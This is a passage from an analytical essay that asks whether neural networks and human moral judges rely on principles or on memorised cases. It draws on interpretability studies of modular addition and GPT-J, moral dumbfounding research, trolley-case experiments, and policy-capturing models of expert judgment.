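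Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's activations and measuring its loss, which is close to zero when the network gives the correct answers high probability. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas made of sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the hidden activations that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
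| Remove those parts and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. This is strong evidence that the circular method produces the answers. Removing the proposed mechanism left the network unable to add, whereas Meng and colleagues' edits to language models could have worked by adding a competing influence.

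The network learned to use sines and cosines without anyone building them in, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the result as a learned algorithm. A person would probably add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary instead. Both methods give the same answers, so only the interventions show which one the network uses.

### From memorised pairs to a general method

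Nanda and colleagues also tracked the two ways of answering during training. At each stage, they removed the five frequencies from the output and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs.

For the first 1,400 passes this made little difference, because the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, its answers to the same pairs depended more and more on the five frequencies, but it still failed on new pairs. The memorised answers disappeared only after that, and accuracy on new pairs then jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which had interfered with the general method.

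So one network can contain a principle and many memorised cases at the same time. Someone who judged it at pass 9,000 by its answers to new pairs would conclude that it had only memorised. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly distinguishes mechanisms that memorise from mechanisms that generalise, and proposes that only these two kinds matter for the network's loss on this task.

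The change depends on weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks all the weights. If two mechanisms give equally good answers, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. Memorising each extra pair increases the total size of the weights, while the circular method uses the same weights for every pair. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks in this experiment never generalised.

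### Forming nouns by analogy

Few patterns in the text that language models learn from are as exact as modular addition. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) studied how English turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" (availability) and those in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" take either.

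They invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings and recorded which noun the language model GPT-J preferred, averaging over 12 different prompts. They chose GPT-J because its training texts are public. This allowed them to train two simpler models on the adjectives and nouns from those texts. One model learns rules, such as that adjectives in "-tive" take "-ity", and applies the rule it has most confidence in. The other stores all the known words and lets the most similar ones decide. Each came in two versions, one that counted every word once and one that counted every occurrence. The better version of each predicted GPT-J's choices as follows:

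| Ending | Invented example | Rules | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how the models can differ. The rule model gives it "-ity", as do most real adjectives in "-lative" (88 take "-ity" and 27 take "-ness"). But "manipulative" is especially similar to "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training texts while "manipulativity" occurs 26 times. The analogy model that counts every occurrence therefore chooses "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J. Hofmann and colleagues report that people differ from GPT-J here because they go by how many different words follow a pattern rather than how often each word occurs.

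Hofmann and colleagues conclude that their findings refute the idea that GPT-J forms these nouns by rule. The table alone is too weak to support that conclusion. The difference for "-ive" is not statistically significant, and for the variable endings neither model predicts more than about 70% of GPT-J's choices, while random guessing would predict half. GPT-J might also use rules that the rule model cannot learn.

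They also point out that, for the regular endings, GPT-J's preference for a form depends on how often the individual word occurs, even when the pattern has hardly any exceptions. A rule that adds "-ness" to every adjective in "-ish" would not explain this. But GPT-J could have memorised common nouns and still apply a rule to the rest, just as the network that learned modular addition memorised some answers while acquiring a general method. The evidence shows that individual remembered words affect GPT-J's choices, but it doesn't show that GPT-J has no rules.

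### Arithmetic by heuristics

A network might do even ordinary arithmetic without a general method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". It assigns individual units to narrow patterns in the problem or the result. For example, it assigns one unit in layer 30 to two heuristics, one for results that match the digits 005 and one for results from 4 to 6. The answers this unit promotes most include 5, 05 and 005.

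Many such patterns could together produce an exact answer. Suppose a model has to add 38 and 27. One unit responds when the first number is between 35 and 40 and the second is between 25 and 30, and it raises the score of every answer between 60 and 70. Another responds when one number ends in 8 and the other in 7, and it raises the score of every answer that ends in 5. Only 65 gets support from both. Without the second unit, the model may fail on 38 + 27 and 18 + 47 but still get 38 + 26 right.

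The circular method also adds up several partial scores, none of which would be enough alone. But all five of its frequencies use the same formula and contribute to every sum, whereas each heuristic covers only some of the sums. Enough heuristics could still cover every sum. For example, a set with one unit for each pair of final digits would get the last digit of every sum right, and could be described by the rule that the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers. Whether a bag of heuristics amounts to a principle therefore depends partly on how complete it is.

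### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict the paths of planets from ten million sequences, totaling 20 billion tokens. It was very good at predicting orbits it had not seen. Newton explained such orbits with a simple law, under which the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned this law.

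Their first test, an inductive bias probe, examines how a model extrapolates when it learns something new. If the model relied on Newtonian mechanics, its extrapolations should depend on the quantities that Newton's laws use to describe the state of a solar system, such as positions, velocities and masses. They depended on these only weakly. For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, and its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

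This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not require the law that best explains the data, but weaker evidence that the model learned no principle at all. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton, and someone who knew only Kepler's laws could predict where a planet would go without knowing what force acted on it. The model may have learned something like Kepler's laws, or many local patterns in the shapes of orbits. To tell which, an experimenter would have to look for Kepler's quantities inside the model and change them.

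### Telling a principle from a set of regularities

Under this report's definition, "verbs in *-eep* form the past tense in *-ept*" is also a principle, though a very narrow one with exceptions such as "seep". Networks clearly learn regularities this narrow, so the question is whether they learn broader ones that replace them. Three kinds of evidence are relevant to this question.

One test is how a system behaves outside the range of its training cases. Suppose a system has learned to double the numbers from 1 to 10 and is then given 100. It will output 20 if it copies the answer for the nearest number it knows, and 200 if it has learned a relation between variables. Few of the experiments above test this. The new verbs and invented adjectives were made of familiar sounds. The network that learned modular addition was tested on new pairs, but it had seen each of the 113 numbers in training,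 and it has no input for any other. The orbit model did badly at predicting a quantity that was new to it. However, a system that fails outside a range may still have learned a principle within it, just as Newton's law is a principle even though it gives a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury.

Another sign of a principle is compression, since a principle takes less space to write down than the cases it covers. Counting weights is a poor way to measure this. The transformer that adds numbers has more than 200,000 weights, while a table of all the correct answers would have only 12,769 entries. The network is still compressed in the sense that a few formulas can replace most of what it does. If a short description can replace the hidden units without changing the answers, that is good evidence of a principle. The past-tense network has about as many weights, but nobody has given a comparably short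 description that reproduces both its correct answers and errors such as "membled".

The third is a shared mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor. Nanda and colleagues found one in the modular addition network by removing the five frequencies. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-J's choices with those of other models without disabling anything inside GPT-J, so their results show which description fits its behaviour better but not which mechanism produces it.

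These kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. A system could use one mechanism for all cases and still fail outside its training range, or it could use many heuristics that together cover every case. The modular addition network is a clear example of a learned principle mainly because the evidence from compression and the evidence from interventions support the same conclusion.

### Task, training and scale

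The task explains much of the difference between these results. Modular addition has one short formula and no exceptions, so a network that finds the formula can discard everything else. No such formula determines whether an English adjective forms a noun in "-ity" or "-ness". A language model that applied a single rule to every adjective in "-ive" would predict real text less accurately than one that also remembered particular words, so judging by analogy is a reasonable solution here rather than a failure to find the principle. Moral and medical judgments seem closer to English nouns than to modular addition, so a network that learned them well would probably combine general regularities with many exceptions.

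The circular method also works for some other tasks, including multiplication. With p = 7, the numbers from 1 to 6 are all powers of 3, if we subtract 7 as often as necessary. For example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup>, 6 is 3<sup>3</sup> and 5 is 3<sup>5</sup>. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5, the correct answer. Multiplication becomes addition on a circle of six exponents. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses this fact to compare addition with multiplication for p = 113. It tests whether networks can skip the memorising phase if their design leaves less room for memorisation.

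A network's design can also affect which method it finds. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions earlier work in which networks that lacked attention solved modular addition without the trigonometric identities. But the circular method also appears outside small transformers that read symbols. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, learned to add numbers shown as pictures. Like the transformers, it generalised late and combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

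When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on enough of the possible pairs, performance on training pairs and new pairs improved together, with no separate phase of memorisation. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) increased the number of terms in the sum from two to five and found that the sudden jump became weaker. Whether a sudden jump occurs is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a network has found a principle.

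There is much less evidence about scale. A larger model has room for more general mechanisms, but also for more memorised cases, so size alone does not predict which it will rely on. GPT-J is an early and fairly small model, and its tendency to use analogy may not carry over to the models of late 2026. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more circuits on much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. Recent models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could add one digit at a time, as children learn to at school, even if its weights contained only heuristics for adding numbers in a single step. Its correct answers would then come from a principle it had made explicit, and we could learn little from them about whether its weights contained a general method for single-step addition.

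## Whether principles were at work when people cannot state them

People often make a moral judgment immediately but cannot say what it is based on. Perhaps no principle produced the judgment and any reasons they give afterward are invented, or perhaps a principle produced it without coming to mind. Much of the debate over which explanation is right concerns a story about a brother and sister.

### Julie and Mark

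Julie and Mark are college students travelling together in France. One night they decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception and enjoy it, but decide not to do it again. They keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Was it OK for them to have sex?

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, put this question to 31 students at the University of Virginia. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) describes the procedure. An interviewer asked the students for their reasons and then played devil's advocate, mainly by pointing out that the story rules out harm. The share of students who said the act was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. The other 68% still condemned it, and many people who hear the story end up saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. The researchers called this state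 moral dumbfounding. A doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), still described their study as the only direct evidence for it.

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, built a general theory on results of this kind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People go on condemning the act after they have lost every reason they offered.
2. Those reasons were therefore not what kept the verdict in place.
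3. Something else must have produced the verdict, most plausibly a quick flash of revulsion.
4. People looked for reasons only because someone asked for them. When they offered these reasons as their grounds, they were confabulating, which means sincerely giving reasons that had played no part in the judgment.

According to Haidt's social intuitionist model, intuitions cause most moral judgments, and reasoning follows, usually to influence other people. Someone defending a verdict is like a lawyer building a case, although she feels like a judge looking for the truth. The model allows that reasoning occasionally produces a judgment. Haidt presents it as a plausible alternative to older theories, not as an established fact, and he does not claim that people ought to judge by intuition.

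He also warns against taking a person's beliefs as the cause of her verdict just because the two go together. People who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception. That belief may have led them to oppose abortion, or they may have adopted it because they already felt that abortion was wrong.

The weak point of the argument is the move from the second step to the third, because a student whose stated reasons fail may still have unstated ones.

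### Morphological rationalism

In *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons oppose the intuitionist view that people reach moral verdicts without relying on principles. They hold that a moral principle can belong to what Horgan and Tienson call morphological content, the information in the mind's standing structure. The principle can then produce a verdict without the person rehearsing it, so her failure to state it does not show that it was absent.

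In their book proposal *Illuminating Reasons*, Horgan and Timmons give the example of Nicholas, a professor with an article due the next day. The editors have already extended his deadline once. He is leaving his office to spend the afternoon writing in the library when he sees Tom, a struggling student with a logic exam the next day, coming up the stairs. Tom has not seen him. Nicholas hesitates for an instant, then goes back into his office to help.

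Nicholas does not think he has to. Tom could have come during the previous week's office hours, and he has missed several appointments. But Nicholas also knows that Tom needs at least a C to graduate, that a job depends on it, and that the editors could wait another day or two. Hardly any of this crosses his mind. If someone asked him for a principle, he would say something like "other things being equal, it is better to protect something as important as a student's future than to keep a minor commitment." He would agree that the principle explains his decision, but would deny that he had gone through it in his head.

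Horgan and Timmons think their view explains these answers better than intuitionism does. But Nicholas is an invented character, so his answers can only remind readers of their own experience. Haidt could also accept all of them, since a person who confabulates sincerely will also say that her principle explains her decision. To separate the views, a questioner has to do more than ask for reasons:

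| What the questioner does | If the person is confabulating | If a principle guided her |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the background to the verdict | She searches for something that sounds acceptable | She can quickly name facts that bear on it |
| Refutes a reason she gave | She keeps the verdict and looks for another reason | The verdict weakens, unless she has other reasons |
| Changes a fact that the principle makes relevant | The verdict changes only if her feeling does | The verdict changes as the principle implies |
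| Tells her the principle | She may accept or reject it, whichever suits her case | She should recognise it as a reason |

The second row shows why the dumbfounding study is hard to interpret. A person who keeps her verdict may be ignoring reasons, or she may have reasons that the interviewer hasn't answered. We can't tell which without knowing what else she believes.

A judgment made without reasoning may still depend on earlier reasoning. Saunders (2017), in *The Necessity of Moral Reasoning*, distinguishes three claims: that reasoning is necessary for making each judgment, for developing a mature capacity to judge, and for maintaining that capacity. Evidence that people judge without conscious reasoning counts only against the first. He reads Horgan and Timmons as defending the second, on which people have internalised the results of earlier reasoning. But he points out that children might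 use reasoning to learn rules that are merely their culture's customs. Evidence that a principle guides someone would therefore not show that the principle is good.

### Did people really lack reasons?

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students had never believed the story. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable its assurances were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the assurance that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but only 25 for the assurance that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the assurance that nobody would suffer any bad consequences.

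The next study was an interview with 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the act. They could choose reasons from a list and add their own. The interviewer then told 19 of them that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed her verdict. The average number of listed reasons fell from about two to 0.3. Of the 21, 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, so by the usual signs they were dumbfounded.

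The interviewer then asked what the students actually believed. None of the 21 could believe that the act would have no bad consequences for Julie, Mark or the people close to them. Seventeen had also given reasons that the interviewer's argument did not address, such as that the act could have caused harm or that incest is wrong in itself. When the interviewer asked about the contradiction, the students agreed they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

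A third study, with 53 students, looked for people who had no reason left to condemn the act. To qualify, a student had to believe the story's assurances and hold that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students qualified, and only four had condemned the act when asked weeks earlier. One of the four said he had only been reporting the usual norm. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to the other three, one changed her verdict, another gave up the principle that only harmful acts are wrong, and the third kept his verdict and could not or would not resolve the conflict. Royzman and colleagues therefore estimate the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, or 1.9%.

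The study cannot show that dumbfounding is as rare as that figure suggests, because only three of the 53 students could have counted as dumbfounded. One of them did, but three people are too few to establish a rate. Comparing the groups is more informative, and shows that verdicts clearly correlate with beliefs about harm and norms. Only four of the 14 students without a reason had condemned the act, compared with 32 of the other 39.

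But the beliefs may have come from the verdicts, as Haidt warned in the case of abortion. Royzman and colleagues accept that many students may have felt that the act was wrong and inferred from this that the siblings would suffer. They reply that these students would still have had a reason. This is a good answer to the claim that people have no reasons, but it doesn't show that the reason produced the verdict.

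McHugh similarly objects in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that endorsing a reason is not enough to show that it guided a judgment. The published version, *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), excludes people from the count of the dumbfounded only if they both gave a reason themselves and endorsed it when they saw it. Some people were still dumbfounded by this standard. Few of them applied harm-based reasons consistently across contexts.

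The stricter standard makes it likely that dumbfounding occurs, but it is no evidence against morphological rationalism, which expects people to be guided by principles they have trouble putting into words. The inconsistency is more of a problem for that view. If a principle about harm produced the verdict on Julie and Mark, it should also affect verdicts about other harmful acts. (Horgan and Timmons could answer that their principles have exceptions, but the more exceptions they allow, the less the theory predicts.)

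### The risk of harm

The interviewer's argument leaves one reason for condemning Julie and Mark unanswered, which is the risk they took. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that people condemn the two because neither could have known beforehand that everything would turn out well. We condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely on the same grounds, since he might have killed someone, and learning that he didn't does not change our minds.

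In their first experiment, 238 people rated how likely harm had been and how wrong the act was. The researchers made Julie and Mark first cousins to get a wider spread of answers. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. For another story, in which a laboratory assistant cooks and eats a piece of a discarded corpse, it was 0.42. In a second group, however, wrongness was more strongly correlated with disgust (0.80 for the cousins' story) than with risk (0.61 for the same story).

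To find out whether thoughts of risk affect verdicts, Stanley and colleagues then gave some people three ways in which the act could have gone badly, such as that the contraception might have failed. Others read three neutral alternatives, such as that the pair might have gone to Switzerland. Everyone rated wrongness on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Story | After neutral alternatives | After possible harms |
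|---|---|---|
| Cousins | 4.57 | 5.04 |
| Corpse | 6.11 | 6.46 |

Possible harms therefore have a small influence on verdicts. But as with Meng and colleagues' edits to language models, something that changes a judgment need not have caused the original one. People who read only the neutral alternatives still gave the corpse story a rating above 6, and the experiment does not show what produced that rating. The list of harms may also have made the act seem more disgusting, but the researchers did not measure disgust in this experiment. A more direct test would remove the risk, in a story that people believed, and measure how much less they condemned the act.

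### Three principles about harm

A verdict on a single case cannot show whether a general principle is at work, because it fits too many principles. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) therefore began with patterns in people's verdicts and then asked for their reasons. They tested three principles that Hauser and colleagues had proposed as part of a moral grammar: harm is worse if someone causes it by acting, intends it as a means, or touches the victim.

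Four of their cases involve a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless something stops it:

- Frank pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body slows the boxcar.
- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the bridge, for the same purpose.
- Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling, but lets him fall so that he slows the boxcar.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track. As a side effect, the lever drops a man in front of it.

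Evan's case differs from each of the others in one respect. Unlike Frank, he doesn't touch the man. Unlike Jeff, he acts. Unlike Dennis, he needs the man's body to stop the boxcar. If people judge Evan more harshly than Dennis, it is probably because Evan harms someone as a means, while Dennis does so as a side effect.

The experiment had 18 such pairs, on subjects that also included boats, burning and sharks, and 332 people rated every case on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). All 18 differences went in the direction that the principles predict, and 17 were statistically significant. The researchers then showed people pairs on which their own verdicts had followed a principle, with the two cases side by side, and asked them to explain the difference. They sorted the 526 explanations as follows, and one explanation could fall under more than one heading:

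| Explanation | Action | Means or side effect | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that accounts for the verdicts | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that the cases differ morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Gave a principle that does not fit the verdicts | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Claimed a slip, or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

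These are shares of explanations, not of people, since each person could explain up to five pairs. Of the successful explanations, 95% relied on the principle the researchers had in mind. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) also studied the distinction between means and side effects, using a large online sample.

The middle column is much better evidence for unstated principles than anything in the Julie and Mark studies. People could seldom explain why they judged Evan more harshly than Dennis, and some denied that there was any difference. Yet the same distinction affected their verdicts in cases involving boats, burning and sharks. Someone who heard only their explanations might have concluded that they had no principle.

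The figure may also be low for another reason. In five of the six pairs, the difference between means and side effects was small, between 0.24 and 0.5 points on the scale. Some people may have followed the principle on a particular pair by accident, and they would naturally have trouble explaining it. Cushman and colleagues partly answer this. When they took the size of the difference in each pair into account, people still explained some principles much better than others. But their results are averages, and do not show how many individuals each principle guided.

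Being able to state a principle also doesn't show that a person used it consciously. Anyone who sees the cases of Frank and Evan side by side can notice that only Frank touches the man. Cushman and colleagues think people came to state the contact principle this way, because many of them rejected it once they saw it. One wrote that they had been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

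That reaction is awkward for Horgan and Timmons, who expect people to recognise the background of a verdict as justifying it. Some people's verdicts followed a principle that they did not accept as a justification. Horgan and Timmons could reply that contact influenced these people without being one of their reasons, but they would then need a way to tell reasons from mere influences. They could not use the ability to state a principle as the test, because people stated the contact principle more often than the one about means and side effects.

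### Miller's objection

The philosopher Christian Miller finds morphological rationalism more plausible than Haidt's theory, but fears that it may lead to scepticism about our own motives. He draws on experiments showing that bystanders are less likely to help when other people are present. In one review of 48 studies, 75% of people helped when they were alone, but fewer than 53% helped when they were with others who were secretly working for the experimenter. When the others were ordinary participants, 50% helped alone and 22% helped with others present. He also mentions Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks.

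Suppose a woman walks past a man slumped in a doorway while other people do the same. She later says, sincerely, that she judged him to be drunk, not ill. She would not accept "nobody else stopped" as a justification, but if she had been alone, she might have thought he was ill and helped him. A tendency to do as others do could shape her judgments without coming to mind, just as Horgan and Timmons think principles do. She could not tell from her own experience whether her judgment came from the principle she cites or from the behaviour of the crowd.

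Part of the bystander effect may be reasonable, since other people's calm is some evidence that nothing is wrong. That would not explain Milgram's results, or another finding Miller cites, that people in groups are less willing even to take a coupon for a free burger. But the experiments mostly measure what people do, and a person can fail to help while judging that she should. They are a problem for a theory of judgment only to the extent that the crowd also affects what people think is right.

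Horgan and Timmons answer the general charge of confabulation by claiming only that giving reasons is normally not confabulation. They accept that emotion can distort a judgment, but say that in a wise and virtuous person, emotions such as guilt and sympathy are sensitive to reasons. They regard introspective reports as fallible evidence that should be checked against other people's reports and measurements of behaviour.

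This reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. The woman in the street cannot tell by introspection whether she is being wise on this occasion. Experiments are more helpful, because researchers can vary the number of onlookers and measure how behaviour changes. But they usually show the average effect of a crowd, so she would still not know what had influenced her. If Miller is right, people can have principles in the structure of their minds and still be poor judges of when those principles are at work.

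### Structure or hidden rule?

If a principle about means and side effects does guide people who can't state it, it could lie in the structure of their minds, as Horgan and Timmons believe, or it could be an explicit rule that operates outside awareness, as on the classical view. In either case, people would show the same pattern of verdicts and have trouble explaining it. Cushman and colleagues say they use "principle" only for a factor that consistently changes verdicts, and assume nothing about the mechanism behind it. Horgan and Timmons base their case for structure on Horgan and Tienson's argument about how minds handle relevant information, not on these experiments.

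The effect of making harm a means instead of a side effect ranged from 0.24 points in a case about chemicals to 1.12 in a case about burning, and the effect of contact ranged from 0.10 to 1.07. We would expect this variation if verdicts came from a network that had learned from many different examples, while a stored rule should apply in much the same way whatever the subject. A stored rule could still produce the same spread if other rules applied to some of the cases, or if people found certain acts so bad that one more objection made little difference.

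The other result comes from Cushman and Young (2011), who tested whether the principles belong to morality at all, a question Hauser and colleagues had left open. They found that the distinctions between acting and not acting, and between means and side effects, also affect people's nonmoral representations of events, which in turn help to produce their moral verdicts. If so, the mind may contain no separate moral rule that says harm is worse as a means. The principle would describe how a general objection to causing harm combines with the way people understand causes and intentions. This counts against a stored moral rule for each principle, but the general systems that represent causes and intentions might themselves use stored rules.

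If an intervention changed all the verdicts about means and side effects together, that would suggest that they have a common cause. But the cause could be either a single stored rule or a set of connections that all the cases share, so even this result might not show whether a principle was at work.

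## Whether principles can be recovered from a record of judgments

Cushman and colleagues found that people's verdicts followed a principle about means and side effects that few of those people could state. The researchers could detect the principle because they already had it in mind and wrote their cases to test it. An observer without a candidate principle has to infer one from a record of cases and verdicts.

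### Policy capturing

The oldest method is policy capturing. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using it to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. It has four steps:

1. The observer describes every case by the same list of features, each expressed as a number.
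2. The expert rates each case.
3. The observer uses linear regression to find the weights that bring the weighted sum of the features as close as possible to the ratings, which means making the squared differences add up to as little as possible.
4. The weights then serve as a statement of the expert's policy.

Suppose the formula that best fits a professor's ratings of applicants is 0.6 times the exam score plus 0.4 times the average grade, with both on the same scale. Exams then carry 1.5 times as much weight as grades in her policy, although she may never have thought about it.

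In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) applied the method to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. The patients' actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic, were on record. A weighted sum of the scores correlated at about 0.77 with the typical clinician's ratings, even though clinicians believed that the task depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

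Goldberg then compared each clinician with a model that had learned only from that clinician's ratings. The clinicians' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses on average, and the models' ratings correlated 0.31. The model was more accurate in 25 of the 29 pairs, although it had never been given a correct diagnosis. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

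A clinician may rate the same profile differently when she is tired or bored, whereas a model always applies the same weights. On the other hand, the model loses anything she knows that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg gives a formula for the model's advantage that sets these effects against each other:

g × b × (1 − m) − c × √(1 − b²) × √(1 − m²)

The letters stand for four correlations, given here with their values for the typical clinician:

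- m (0.77) is the correlation between her ratings and her model;
- b (0.46) is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum;
- g (0.68) is the correlation between her model and that best sum;
- c (0.08) is the correlation between what her model misses in her ratings and what the best sum misses in the diagnoses.

The model gains about 0.07 from consistency and loses about 0.045 from the missing knowledge, which leaves the difference of roughly 0.03. The typical clinician therefore knew something that her weights leave out, but her inconsistency hurt her judgments more than this knowledge helped them.

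Dawes and his colleague Corrigan asked whether such models succeed because they capture the expert's principles. They replaced the expert's weights with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each feature counted, and also tried equal weights. The table gives the average correlation with the right answers in five studies:

| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
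|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Models with random weights did about as well as models with the judges' own weights, and models with equal weights did better in every study. A model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that its weights match the expert's.

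Experts have to tell the modeler which features matter and in which direction each counts. Dawes thinks experts are good at this. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features they had coded did. If this is typical, much of an expert's tacit knowledge goes into seeing the features, which she does before policy capturing begins.

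### Different rules that fit the same record

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that an equation can reproduce someone's judgments without describing how she reaches them. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula doesn't show how either is built. Similarly, judgments that fit X + Y fit √(X² + Y² + 2XY) equally well, as long as the sum is not negative. Quine raised the same problem about grammars.

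Those two equations always give the same answer, but in practice an observer also has trouble telling apart rules that give different answers. In the ellipse experiment, the value of an ellipse was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were numbers for its size, shape and shade. How much size counts depends entirely on the other two features. Holists say something similar about reasons, although here a higher number for size never lowers the value. Even so, a plain sum of the three numbers has a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. An observer who saw that figure might well conclude, wrongly, that each feature has a fixed weight.

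Even if the judges do use fixed weights, it can be hard to find out what they are. Suppose one judge weights two features 0.6 and 0.4, and another weights them 0.4 and 0.6. Both features are standardised, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r is the correlation between the features, the correlation between the two judges' scores is

(0.48 + 0.52r) / (0.52 + 0.48r)

The correlation between the judges' scores is about 0.92 if the features are independent, and about 0.996 if the features have a correlation of 0.9. In the second case, an ordinary record of verdicts would barely show that the judges disagree about which feature matters more. Estimating the weights as precisely as with independent features would take about five times as many verdicts, because the number needed is proportional to 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the features.

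Cases where the features conflict are much more useful. If the first feature is 2 and the second is −2, one judge scores the case 0.4 and the other scores it −0.4. But such cases almost never occur when the features are so closely related. The observer would have to invent one, and a judge may not treat an invented case as she would a real one.

The observer could also ask the judges how they weigh the information, but someone can evidently apply a simple policy consistently and still misdescribe it. Hoffman had people rate the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, then divide 100 points among the nine according to their importance. One judge's points closely matched the weights fitted to the ratings. Another's did not, even though a weighted sum predicted his ratings better than the first judge's.

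A psychologist in a related study gave a much more elaborate account of how he rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said some scores mattered only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. A model built to his description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. The ellipses show that a weighted sum can imitate a rule about combinations, so its success does not refute his account. But a model based on an accurate account should have done better than the plain sum. The fitted weights also gave the pairs less importance than he did. Hoffman remarks that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but cautions against generalising from one judge.

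### Finding missing principles with a network

Policy capturing can weigh only the features and combinations that the observer thought to include. A neural network can find others if it has enough data, but no one can read them from its weights. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) therefore uses a network to find the mistakes in a simpler model.

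The data come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot save everyone. The study used 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. Its simple model assigns a value to each of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog. A side's value is the sum of its characters' values, minus one penalty if saving that side means swerving and another if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. If the left and right sides have values L and R, the probability of saving the left side is e<sup>L</sup> / (e<sup>L</sup> + e<sup>R</sup>).

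The method, which they call scientific regret minimization, goes as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the choices from the full description of each dilemma.
2. Fit the simple model to the same choices.
3. Find the dilemmas on which the two make the most different predictions.
4. Work out what these dilemmas have in common and add it to the simple model as a principle.
5. Repeat until the simple model predicts about as well as the network.
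6. Test the new principles in experiments with other people.

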